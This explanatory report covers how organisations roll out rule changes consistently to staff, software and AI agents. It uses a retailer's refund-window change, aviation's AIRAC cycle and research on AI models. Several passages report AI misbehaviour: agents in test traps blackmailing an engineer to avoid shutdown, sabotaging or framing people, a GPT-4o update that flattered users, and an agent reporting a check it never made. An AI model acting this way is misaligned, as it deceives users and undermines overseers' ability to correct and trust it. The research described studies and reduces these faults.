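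That target doesn't mean that the models catch up every three months. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the same admission about the October revision and was testing new training methods.

OpenAI gives four reasons why a model's behaviour may not match the policy. The first is a lag, and it is the only one that ends when training catches up. Training can also accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the policy, and it can't cover every situation. Finally, a model may produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

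### Whether training carries over to new situations

No developer can train a model on every case, so a new policy has to affect cases that were not in the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this at Anthropic using fictional traps, in which an AI agent with a goal comes across an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose original training text predates the test's publication.

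The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faced a similar trap and avoided it. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new replies using extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The new replies contained more reasoning about why the unethical action was wrong, and training on them reduced misbehaviour much more.

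Another set of examples looked quite different from the test. In each one, a user with an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant gave it. The assistant had no tools and no decision of its own to make. The table compares the results and lists the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| What Sonnet 4 was trained on | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the traps |
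|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar traps, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar traps, with the right action and better reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Claude drafted the advice, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The written policy therefore made a large difference, but it did so through examples carefully rewritten to match it.

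Another drawback of training on the traps themselves was that it reduced misbehaviour in similar traps but not in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. A developer could not have learned this from the test score alone.

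Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The material was not about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different written policies.

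Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He said his team, which studies what happens inside models, was changing its priorities partly because of the need to anticipate the effects of training.

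The two accounts are compatible because Lindsey was describing what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues were describing what is possible with a good method on two fairly small models. They tried many sets of examples and identified the ones that carried over best. Their first attempt, which is what most people would try, carried over badly.

Their explanation of the blackmail also gives a reason to expect more such failures as models are put to new uses. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, and it did not carry over well to agents with tools.

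More recent work shows that developers can correct known faults quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. Each training run took about half an hour on a single processor. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But these faults already had public tests. A newly revised policy usually has none, so somebody has to write a test before anyone can train a model against it.

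Teaching good conduct also differs from replacing one rule with another. Blackmail was wrong under every version of Anthropic's policy, so the blackmail results don't show how much of an old rule would survive if a developer reversed it. The model would already have learned from many examples of the old rule. The developer should therefore test specifically for the old behaviour, including in kinds of task that the new training left out.

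### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which was supposed to make it "more proactive". Users soon reported that the model was extremely flattering and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI announced on 29 April that it had withdrawn the update. Its policy, the Model Spec, already discouraged flattery and had not changed, but the new training had moved the model away from it.

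OpenAI described the repair in a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company edited the system prompt late on 27 April, which reduced the problem, and began restoring the earlier version of the model the next day. This took about 24 hours. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, but none of its release tests measured flattery.

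Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that testing a model's answers gave OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. A test for flattery would probably also have caught the fault.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's honesty or personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some models earlier, and announce even small updates. On 6 June 2025, it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. This time automated monitoring had detected the problem, a rise in flagged content. The two faults were different, so the faster detection doesn't prove that the new procedures worked.

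Restoring an earlier version is quick because the developer still has a copy, but it also removes any improvements that came with the update. OpenAI's April update, for example, included changes to how GPT-4o saved memories and solved science problems. More importantly, this method works only if the earlier version followed the current policy, as GPT-4o's roughly did. After a policy change, every earlier version has the old policy trained into it, so restoring one would bring that policy back.

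Flattery was still a problem 18 months later. On the day OpenAI published the October 2026 Model Spec, it updated GPT-6 to flatter people less. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, the update went to people on the Free and Go plans or without an account. The main GPT-6 model for subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change. ChatGPT users could therefore get different behaviour from models with the same name on the same day.

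### Customers who stay on older versions

Businesses that build their own agents usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. They can often keep using a version after the developer removes it from its own product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 14 October, but left the API unchanged both times. A company's agent may therefore stay on the old version until somebody edits its settings, even after OpenAI has moved ChatGPT users to another one.

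Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well several OpenAI models followed the Model Spec as it stood in March 2026. They used 596 short conversations, each with a note on what the policy required. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

| Model | Replies that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
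| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

So a company that stayed on GPT-4o was using a model that broke the current policy about twice as often as GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the difference came from OpenAI revising the policy after it trained the older models, and part from the newer models being better at following it, but the scores don't separate the two causes. A newer version doesn't always score higher, as GPT-5 Thinking shows. The conversations were simple, everyday ones in which no agents used tools, so the percentages may not apply to an agent that pays refunds.

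Companies have good reasons to stay on an older version of a model. A business that has tested its agent on 500 invented cases knows how that version handles them, and a new model may ask fewer questions or grant more exceptions. But a company that stays on the older version doesn't get the developer's corrections.

Some API names refer to a fixed version of a model and others to the newest version. In March 2025, OpenAI released an improved GPT-4o immediately under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" and planned to add the improvements to a dated version some weeks later. If the retailer's agent uses a fixed version, the retailer chooses when to switch and can run its refund cases first, but if it uses the newest version, its behaviour can change without anyone at the retailer doing anything. The customer service manager should know which kind of name her agent uses, and should run the cases regularly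 if it refers to the newest version.

She also needs to read the developer's retirement notices. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice of one model's retirement and 90 days' notice of another's. If an API version closed with 30 days' notice in mid-February, the retailer would have to test a new model and a new refund rule at the same time.

### Models that recall an old rule

A model also learns facts from its original training text, including laws that have since changed. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which that text ends. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024, so the model's newest knowledge went from about 14 months old to about seven that day.

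An update with more recent training text can still leave a model out of date on some rules. American states, for example, normally get the new SNAP amounts in August, for use from 1 October. In January 2025, both versions of GPT-4o were out of date on these amounts, because their training text ended in November 2023 and June 2024 and could include only amounts that expired on 30 September 2024.

A training cutoff after the change doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Soon after a rule changes, there may be years of web pages about the old version and only a few about the new one, so a model trained on them may still give the old rule. This can affect the retailer even if all its own systems are correct. A customer who asks a general-purpose chatbot about returns in April may be told that she has 60 days, and the retailer can't edit that model.

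Developers can teach a model new facts through training. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information in questions and answers. For a single changed rule, however, it is much easier to supply the current text with the task. In Digital Government Hub's experiments, this was enough to correct GPT-4o's answers about SNAP limits. Newer models may recall more, but no model can recall a rule written after its training cutoff.

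Supplying the text leaves two risks. If the search for the document fails, the model may answer from its training data, and the answer will look no different from a correct one. If the document covers only part of the rule, the model may fill in the rest from an older version. For example, if an agency supplies a new income limit but leaves out a new definition of a household, the model could compare the new limit with an income it calculated using the old definition.

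The system's owner can test for the first risk by running the same invented cases twice, once with the current text and once without. Where the answers differ, a failed search would produce a wrong decision. For cases like these, the software should check that the text has loaded and, if it hasn't, send the case to a person.

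## Bringing the change into force for staff and machines on the same date

A system with the new rule in the right place can still start applying it on the wrong day, and so can an employee. A shop assistant who reads the board's email in mid-February may start quoting the 30-day limit two weeks early, while the contractor's system may still be approving refunds on day 45 in May. Until everyone has switched, customers may get different answers depending on whom they ask.

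### Aviation's 28-day cycle

Since 1964, aviation has used a shared schedule called AIRAC (Aeronautical Information Regulation and Control) to bring changes into force for staff and machines on the same date. When a country moves an air route or changes a radio frequency, pilots' charts, controllers' procedures and the computers that guide aircraft all have to change together. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, holds that pilots, controllers and computers can work from "the same information base" only if countries keep to the schedule.

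Important aviation changes take effect worldwide on common dates, which fall every fourth Thursday and which ICAO publishes years ahead. ICAO's *Annex 15* (2018), the international standard, lists the changes that must follow this schedule, including those to routes, approach procedures, radio beacons and runways. Countries may not pick another date for a planned, operationally significant change that requires new maps or an update to navigation databases. The timetable below is for a new approach procedure that takes effect on 18 February 2027.

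| Date | Distance from the effective date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | 42 days before | The country's information service sends out the change |
| 21 January | 28 days before | Latest day for the change to reach its recipients |
| 29 January | 20 days before | Flight computers often need the data by now |
| 18 February | – | Pilots, controllers and computers switch |
| 18 March | 28 days after | The country may alter the procedure again |

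For a major change, such as a new runway at an international airport, ICAO recommends that the information arrive 56 days ahead.

ICAO's *Aeronautical Information Management (AIM) AIRAC Adherence* (2012) explains why recipients need so long. They have to interpret the change and re-code it for their own systems, correct mistakes in the publication, compare it with other data such as flight plans, and distribute the result to aircraft that may be anywhere in the world. The two weeks between sending and arrival allowed time for postal delivery. Countries were also supposed to avoid the date that falls between 21 December and 17 January, when fewer people are at work.

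The common dates give a chart publisher that serves a hundred countries about 13 deadlines a year, all known in advance, instead of a new one for every change. Because of the 28-day freeze after each date, nobody has to install a correction while still distributing the original.

A country with no changes for a date must announce that too, at least one cycle ahead, so a recipient who hears nothing knows that a message has gone missing. The retailer's contractor, hearing nothing, would instead assume that the refund window is still 60 days.

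Several aviation rules keep the versions for people and machines consistent. ICAO requires countries to synchronise their published manuals with their digital data sets. The Irish Aviation Authority's *Guidance Material on Aeronautical Information Regulation and Control (AIRAC)* (2022) requires the effective date in the database to match the one on paper. The UK CAA's *NCO.IDE.H.205 Management of aeronautical databases*, a rule for non-commercial helicopter flights, makes the operator responsible for getting "current and unaltered" databases into each aircraft on time. The operator must also report hazardous errors to the supplier, and the pilot must not use the affected data. For commercial helicopters, the UK CAA's *GM2 CAT.IDE.H.355 Management of aeronautical databases* ties distribution to each database's validity period, and the expiry date makes an outdated copy much easier to catch.

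Some changes can't wait for the next date. If a runway closes suddenly, the information service sends a NOTAM, a short notice that pilots read before they fly. The aircraft's database usually doesn't change until the next update, so the pilot has to remember the correction.

These documents explain how the schedule should work but do not measure how many errors it prevents. Countries also miss the schedule's deadlines, and ICAO (2026) still lists AIRAC adherence among its regional targets for support.

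Data from one source can also appear in two forms. On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The approach chart marked a radio beacon called Rozo with the letter R, but in the flight computer R stood for another beacon, Romeo. A pilot selected R and the aircraft turned towards Romeo. According to the accident report, available from the FAA, a single supplier had provided the data for both the chart and the computer. The mismatch was only one contributing factor.

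Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* also lists the crew's efforts to hurry the landing as a factor. The pilot had skipped a required check with his colleague.

The retailer could have a harmless version of this problem. Its refund engine counts the day of purchase as day 0. A sales assistant who counts it as day 1 will refuse a refund that the engine would approve on the last day of the refund period, even though both apply the current rule. Staff training should therefore use the same worked examples as the engine's tests.

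### Tax tables, sanctions lists and time zones

American employers withhold income tax from wages, and the rules usually change on 1 January. The Internal Revenue Service normally publishes them in December, in one document that has a method for payroll software and tables for employers who calculate by hand. This schedule fails when Congress acts late. Congress settled the 2013 tax rates on 1 January 2013, the new tables came out two days later, and employers had until 15 February to start using them. Such a delay is manageable in payroll because a later payslip or the annual tax return can correct the amount withheld.

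Sanctions usually come without notice, since a warning would give the targets time to move their money. The US Treasury publishes its list of sanctioned people and companies as text for people and as data files for software, and sanctions normally apply from the day a name appears on it. In 2022 the Treasury found that MidFirst Bank had kept accounts open for two people for 14 days after the Treasury listed them. The bank's software supplier checked existing customers against the new names only once a month, but the bank thought it checked all customers every day.

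A current list doesn't help if the software fails to match a name on it. Apple reached a settlement with the Treasury in 2019 after doing business with a sanctioned Slovenian company. The software had failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list.

Phones and computers take their time zones from a public database that volunteers maintain. The maintainers warn governments that with less than a year's notice, some clocks will probably show the wrong time. On 23 March 2023, Lebanon's government gave three days' notice that summer time would start almost four weeks late. Many phones went forward on the original date. Some institutions also rejected the postponement, so for a few days two different times were in use in the country.

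The government then backed down, and the clocks went forward on the night of 29 March. The maintainers had already released a correction for the postponement and had to release another to reverse it. A phone that had installed only the first correction would have been an hour slow for about three weeks. Morocco gave even less notice in October 2018. Two days before the clocks were due to go back, it decided to keep summer time.

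| | Source | Effective date | Notice | Who must install the change | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | National information services | Common dates, 28 days apart | 28 days or more | Aircraft operators | A chart and a computer used one letter for different beacons |
| US payroll tax | The tax agency's tables | Usually 1 January | A few weeks | Employers | The 2013 tables came out after the year had begun |
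| US sanctions | The Treasury's list | Usually the day of publication | None | Banks and other companies | A supplier checked existing customers only monthly |
| Time zones | A public database | Each government chooses | Anything from years to two days | Nobody in particular | Phones in Lebanon followed the old date |

Each of the four routines has a single source for both people and machines. They differ in the other features, and the failures mostly occurred where a feature was weak or missing. Four routines are too few to show which feature matters most, but they suggest when an organisation can do without one. Sanctions work without advance notice because a bank can hold a suspicious payment while it checks, and faces penalties if it doesn't. A phone can't pause the clock while it waits for an update, and nobody is required to update it, so time-zone changes depend almost entirely on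 advance notice.

For the refund rule, the source is the specification and the date is 1 March. The retailer still has to give each owner enough notice and get their confirmation that the rule is in the system. Software can help with the confirmation. A paper from the IHO, the international body for sea charts, recommends that electronic charts warn the crew about updates that failed or were applied out of order. If the retailer changes its policies often, it could also copy the calendar and let planned changes take effect only on the first of a month. Before passing a law, a government can ask its agencies how much notice they need, as the Dutch government does in its implementation tests.

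### An identity check that outlived its rule

One lender had a single source for its policy and an automatic feed to its AI agents, but the new version did not get through from the source to the agents. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes the lender's system, which checks the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. Its agents verify documents, fetch credit records and look up the lender's policy to decide whether an applicant needs an extra verification step. They finish about four in five cases on the same day, while a typical case took two to three days under the earlier process.

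The lender's compliance team decided to drop the extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. The feed delivered the new policy, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. While approval was pending, the agents kept retrieving the old policy and asking these applicants for the extra verification. Internal audit found the problem, which neither the agents nor the monitoring had detected.

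The mistake wasted applicants' time, and Guda and colleagues note that needless demands might also count as unfair treatment under American consumer law. They don't report how long the policy was delayed or how many people were affected. Their account of the approval step is also inconsistent. In one passage they blame its delay for the failure, and in another they describe the step as the remedy that followed. Their proposed fix fits the first version.

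The paper's procedure for finding the current policy has seven steps:

1. Find every policy document for this type of case and jurisdiction.
2. Keep only the documents that someone has approved.
3. Keep only those whose start date has passed and whose expiry date has not.
4. If none remain, record this and send the case to a person.
5. Otherwise, choose the one with the highest version number.
6. Check its digital fingerprint, which would reveal any alteration to the text, and send the case to a person if it doesn't match.
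7. Record which version the case used.

Each step is reasonable, but together they produce the failure. Step 2 removes the new policy because nobody has approved it. The old one is still approved and has not expired, so it passes every test. The paper's automatic audit of each case would also have passed these decisions, because it relies on the same approval labels and dates.

Guda and colleagues propose checking policy dates before approvals. If a newer policy has arrived but nobody has approved it, the system treats the old one as about to be replaced and sends the affected cases to a person.

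| State of the new policy | Original procedure | Repaired procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet delivered | Apply the old policy | Apply the old policy |
| Delivered, awaiting approval | Apply the old policy | Send affected cases to a person |
| Approved and in force | Apply the new policy | Apply the new policy |

The paper reports no test of this repair, which can delay applicants. Cases that the lender's system refers to staff can take up to a week, so an applicant might have been better off doing the unnecessary check. The repair makes more sense where a decision made under the old policy does serious harm, such as cancelling someone's benefits. The software must also be able to identify the cases the new policy affects. The lender handled about 100 cases a day before it introduced the agents. At that volume, a five-day wait for approval would send 500 cases to staff if the software couldn't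 identify the affected ones, but only 150 if it could pick out the 30 a day above the credit score.

The retailer would have to change step 3 so that it compares the policy's dates with the purchase date instead of today's date. Otherwise the procedure would apply the 30-day rule to February purchases.

### How much review a change needs

The lender could have avoided the delay by letting new policies go live without approval. Whether that is better depends on how likely an unreviewed change is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong change would do, and how much harm the delay does.

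Suppose that one in 20 unreviewed updates to the refund rule would contain a mistake as bad as applying 30 days to every purchase from 1 March, and that the retailer would need two weeks to notice. Each such mistake would cause the machines to wrongly refuse 168 customers a day, or 2,352 in all, an average of about 118 wrong decisions per update. A review that keeps the new rule out of the machines on 1 and 2 April would cause about 17 wrong refunds, so it is worth the wait. In May, however, a two-day delay would cause 336 wrong refunds, and going live without review would do less harm on average.

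Reviewing a change before its effective date mostly removes the trade-off between checking it and applying it on time. In aviation, recipients check and correct the data during the notice period, so their checks don't delay the change. The lender's policy had apparently taken effect while it was still waiting for approval. An organisation can prevent this by giving the reviewer a deadline before the effective date and naming a deputy. If both miss the deadline, the affected cases can go to a person, as in the repaired procedure. If an urgent change has no notice period, the best compromise is probably to hold those cases for a few hours while someone reads the new text.

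### Rules that change during a task

A task can start under one rule and finish under another. Suppose the retailer's email agent may refund up to $500 without approval, and the limit falls to $300 on 1 June. On 31 May, the agent agrees to refund $400 but has to wait for the customer's bank details. When they arrive on 2 June, it isn't obvious which limit applies. The specification should name the event whose date determines which rule applies, such as the purchase, the request or the payment. For a spending limit, the payment is the natural choice.

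The agent also has to learn that the limit has changed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice an unannounced change. Eight models chose among four actions in invented scenarios from fields such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined the best action, and the models could run trial cases to work it out. Partway through, one factor in the rule was replaced by another, and the effect of a third was reversed.

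Six of the models had scored well above chance before the change, but their scores fell by an average of 27 points immediately afterwards, and none fully recovered. In 36% of the episodes that the researchers could compare, the model described the rule the same way before and after the change. Requiring more trial cases did not improve the results. The agents seemed poor at choosing informative trials, so just telling an agent to check more often may not help much.

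In Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, the tools changed instead of the rules.

 
Agents had to discover by trial what 28 commands with meaningless names did, then use them to complete five tasks in one session. In one version, a quarter of the names moved to different commands after each task. The share of sessions in which an agent finished all five tasks fell from 32% to 23%, averaged over 15 models. (The paper's much larger fall, from 93% to 3%, compares ordinary names in a stable setting with meaningless names, moving commands, random failures and time limits all at once.)

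The strongest models coped but needed more actions. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished every session, but it averaged 194 actions instead of 116 and called a command by an outdated name about twice per task. With a complete list of the old names, an agent could have traced any moved command in at most six extra calls, but the agents generally searched much more widely. Saved notes helped on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 used outdated names slightly more often with notes than without.

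Newer models have come out since the test, which involved command names rather than policies. But the test was easier than real work in one respect, because a command with the wrong name gives a visibly wrong response, while a refund on day 45 goes through without an error message.

Telling the agent about the change is necessary but may not be enough. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, studied what they call state drift, in which an agent has been given the current fact but acts on an outdated or incomplete version. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long conversations, along with all the evidence needed to answer them. It got 36 wrong, and AI judges from two model families attributed 16 of those errors, about 5% of all the questions, to state drift. Human reviewers tended to attribute fewer errors to it than the judges did.

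The model did far worse on 322 questions that Fan and colleagues designed as traps. With the whole conversation in view, it gave the current answer to 15% of them and the trap answer, often an outdated value, to 64%. Some traps involved a figure calculated from the old value. Similarly, if the email agent tells a customer who bought a coat on 1 March that she has until 30 April, and then receives the 30-day rule, it may go on quoting 30 April, although the correct date is now 31 March.

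Fan and colleagues reduced these errors by having the model write out, in order, how each value had changed, then apply a few fixed rules before answering, such as letting later values replace earlier ones and recalculating any figure that depended on a changed value. In samples of 60 questions, this raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points. The structure of the notes accounted for 15 to 32 of those points, and the extra text for the rest. They designed both the traps and the remedy, so the gains may well be smaller in other settings.

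*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that an old record can override new evidence because nothing marks it as expired. An agent's notes could carry an expiry date, as aviation databases do.

When a rule changes, the software can close open sessions and restart them with the current text, which is safer than relying on the agent to notice the change. The payment system should also run its check with the refund engine immediately before each payment, in case the agent got approval under the old rule. If the agent has already promised a customer the wrong date in writing, her case goes to the head of customer service because the specification doesn't cover it.

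### The refund timetable

The new window takes effect on 1 March but first changes a refund decision on 1 April. The number of affected requests then grows by eight a day until 30 April.

| Date | Late requests under the new rule | Late requests still under the old rule | Share of all 2,000 requests that the change affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–31 March | 0 | 240 a day | 0% |
| 1 April | 8 | 232 | 0.4% |
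| 2 April | 16 | 224 | 0.8% |
| 15 April | 120 | 120 | 6% |
| 29 April | 232 | 8 | 11.6% |
| 30 April onwards | 240 a day | 0 | 12% |

This gives some systems an extra month. If the refund engine doesn't have the new rule by 1 March, its programmer has until the end of the month to install it before the engine wrongly approves a refund. The contractor's system has the same extra month, as does the loyalty scheme, which first has to release points under the new rule on 1 April.

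The website chatbot, the email agent, the printed receipts, the staff and anything else that tells customers about the window all have to switch on 1 March, with no grace period. If the chatbot still quotes 60 days on 2 March, customers will buy on that basis and may come back in April with a screenshot. Staff and automated systems must still give 60 days to anyone who asks about an earlier purchase.

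Working backwards from these dates gives the retailer its deadlines.

| Deadline | What has to be done |
|---|---|
| 21 December | Order the contractor's ten weeks of work, to have it ready on 1 March |
| 21 January | Last day to order that work and still have it ready on 1 April |
| 1 February | Send every owner the complete specification, 28 days ahead |
| 15 February | Finish the review and the tests, and stop changing the specification |
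| 1 March | Switch every system, and have staff and machines quote the new window |
| 31 March | Last day to repair a refund system before it makes a wrong decision |

A manager who reviews March's refunds will see the same results whether or not anybody has updated the systems. Even on 1 April the manager will see little difference, because the contractor's system will probably receive only one or two requests that the new rule would refuse. By 30 April it will receive 42 such requests a day.

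## Checking that decisions changed, and stopping the system if they did not

By the end of March, the owners of all six systems may have told the retailer that the new window is in place. These confirmations show that someone made a change, but not what the systems will decide on 1 April, when the first purchases under the new rule turn 31 days old. The retailer can find out earlier by testing the systems with cases whose correct decisions it already knows.

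### Tests written from the board's decision

A tester needs a source for the correct answer to each test case. If that source is the refund engine's old specification, an engine that still allows 60 days will pass. Australia's checks missed the change from "must" to "may" in roughly this way. In its handbook on automated decisions, the Commonwealth Ombudsman asks agencies to start testing "from first principle", meaning from the legislation itself.

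The retailer's equivalent is the board's decision, plus the specification for details the board left open. Somebody other than the engine's programmer should work out each answer by hand before seeing what the engine does. Six cases are enough to expose the two most likely mistakes, which are leaving everyone with 60 days and giving everyone 30. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Purchase | Refund request | Right answer | A system that gives everyone 60 days | A system that gives everyone 30 days |
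|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 29 April, day 60 | Approve | Approve | **Refuse** |
| 28 February | 30 April, day 61 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 March | 31 March, day 30 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 1 March | 1 April, day 31 | Refuse | **Approve** | Refuse |
| 1 March, a gift | 30 April, day 60 | Send to a manager | **Approve** | **Refuse** |
| 1 March, a gift | 1 May, day 61 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

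The three rows without a wrong answer test whether the engine counts days correctly. An engine that treats the day of purchase as day 1, for example, would refuse the request on 31 March. A tester who chose an easy case, such as a coat returned after ten days, would get the right answer from all of these engines.

Errors in counting days do harm. Australian job seekers whose payments were suspended had four weeks to get back in touch after being told to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in September 2024 the employment department found a fault that counted the four weeks from an earlier notice, which cut the time by two days. A test written from the law, with an invented person who gets back in touch on day 27, would have exposed the fault.

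Each test should cite the sentence of the policy decision it is based on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends this for the rules inside a system, so that anyone can trace each rule to a section of an Act and find the rule when that section changes.

The programmer can run the six cases in February on a copy of the engine with its clock set forward. The web manager can ask the chatbot about the same cases. The retailer may not be allowed to test the contractor's system directly, but an employee can order a coat on 1 March and post it back on 1 April. This order and return also tests the parts of the process that nobody thought to list.

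### Replaying past cases

Invented cases cover only the situations their author thought of. Old requests are messier, and the retailer has about 60,000 from any recent month. It can run them through a copy of the updated system that can't pay anyone or send email, with all the dates moved forward so that every purchase falls on or after 1 March. Before the run, someone writes down the results they expect. If a tenth of the late requests are gifts, the forecast looks like this.

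| Requests in the month | Number | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Days 31 to 60, not a gift | 6,480 | Approval becomes refusal |
| Days 31 to 60, a gift | 720 | Approval becomes a manager's decision, which the old rule did not provide for |
| All others | 52,800 | Nothing changes |

A second run uses the original dates. The outcome should not change for any of the 60,000 requests, because all the purchases were made before the new rule. If refusals appear, the system is applying the 30-day rule to everyone.

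Surprises in the largest group deserve the most attention. A programmer who edits the refund window may accidentally break the rule for faulty goods, which no test of the window would reveal. If one in a thousand of these requests comes out differently, one person can read all of the cases, about 53, in a day.

Staff and machines made mistakes under the old rule too, so the old decisions can't be assumed correct. When the outcomes differ, someone has to check the board's decision to see which is right. In a discretionary case, a replay can show only that the gift reached a manager with the receipt attached, not what the answer should be. A replay will also overstate the number of late requests, because many customers will stop asking once they know the limit is 30 days.

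An AI agent may answer the same case differently on different days, so one correct run proves little. An agent that fails in 10% of runs has a 90% chance of passing any single run.

### How many live decisions to check

Tests and replays use copies, so somebody still has to look at real decisions once the rule is in force. Suppose a share *p* of decisions still follow the old rule. A decision drawn at random is up to date with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all up to date with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one stale decision, the checker needs that probability to be 5% or less, which gives

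*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

For *p* = 2%, this is 2.996 / 0.0202 = 148.3, so the checker needs 149 decisions. For an agent that fails in 10% of runs, the same formula gives 29 runs.

The sample can be much smaller if it includes only cases the change affects. Suppose that in May only the contractor's system still allows 60 days, so it wrongly approves 42 requests a day.

| Where the sample comes from | Decisions a day | Share that is stale | Sample needed |
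|---|---|---|---|
| All refund requests | 2,000 | 2.1% | 142 |
| Requests on days 31 to 60 | 240 | 17.5% | 16 |
| The same, decided by machines | 168 | 25% | 11 |
| The same, decided by the contractor | 42 | 100% | 1 |

The other 1,760 daily requests get the same answer under both rules, so the checker doesn't need to read them. The last row shows that with the list of systems, the retailer needs to check only one late request from each, provided that each system treats all such requests alike. In April, the checker has to sample purchases from before and after 1 March separately, because a sample of only the newer ones would miss customers who are still entitled to 60 days.

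The formula assumes random sampling, in which every decision has the same chance of selection. Taking the first 149 requests of the morning violates this assumption if the contractor sends its results overnight in one batch, and so does letting each owner choose the examples. Sampling from complaints is even worse, because people don't complain about refunds they should not have received.

The formula also works only if the checker recognises every stale decision in the sample. If she misses one in five, the share she can detect falls from 2% to 1.6%, and she needs 186 decisions instead of 149. A clean sample of 149 makes a stale share of 2% or more unlikely, but the share could still be just under 2%, which is almost 40 of the retailer's requests a day.

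This rule is simple enough that the retailer can check most decisions without sampling. A database query can list every refund that a machine approved after day 30 for a purchase made on or after 1 March, and every refusal before day 61 for an earlier purchase. Because the query is another copy of the rule, the retailer should run the six test cases through it too. Sampling is more useful for things a query can't check, such as whether the chatbot quoted the right window or whether the email agent should have recognised a gift.

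The same query gives an exposure count, the number of decisions made so far under a stale rule. If no machine had switched, the count would reach 2,436 by the end of 29 April. From 30 April, each day adds as many as 168 wrong machine decisions, or 1,176 a week. The true number of wrong decisions is a little lower, because managers would have approved some of the gifts.

### What to record about each decision

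Asking the email agent whether it follows the refund policy takes less effort than any of this, but the answer is weak evidence. An agent with the 60-day rule in its instructions can truthfully reply that it follows the policy. An agent with the right rule may also report a check it never made, as one did with an outdated laboratory result in the HANDBOOK.md tests.

The software around the agent should therefore write the log. For each case, it should record which version of the rule the system used, the dates when that version applies, the facts the system relied on and the decision. These invented entries from 20 April show why all four are necessary.

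| Purchase date | Rule version | Version covers purchases | Decision | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 1 | Before 1 March | Refund on day 41 | The old rule is still in use |
| 20 February | 2 | From 1 March | Refusal on day 59 | The new rule reached an old purchase |
| 10 March | 2 | From 1 March | Refund on day 41 | The version is right but the decision is wrong |

A log that recorded only the version number would show no problem in the second and third rows. The version labels also have to come from the board's list of decisions, because an old version can still have a valid approval. This happened at the American lender, where internal audit had to find the outdated policy.

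The Commonwealth Ombudsman says an audit trail should cover changes to both the system and the legislation behind it. Anyone can then calculate the lag between a change in the law and the matching change in the system.

### Who may stop a system, and how fast

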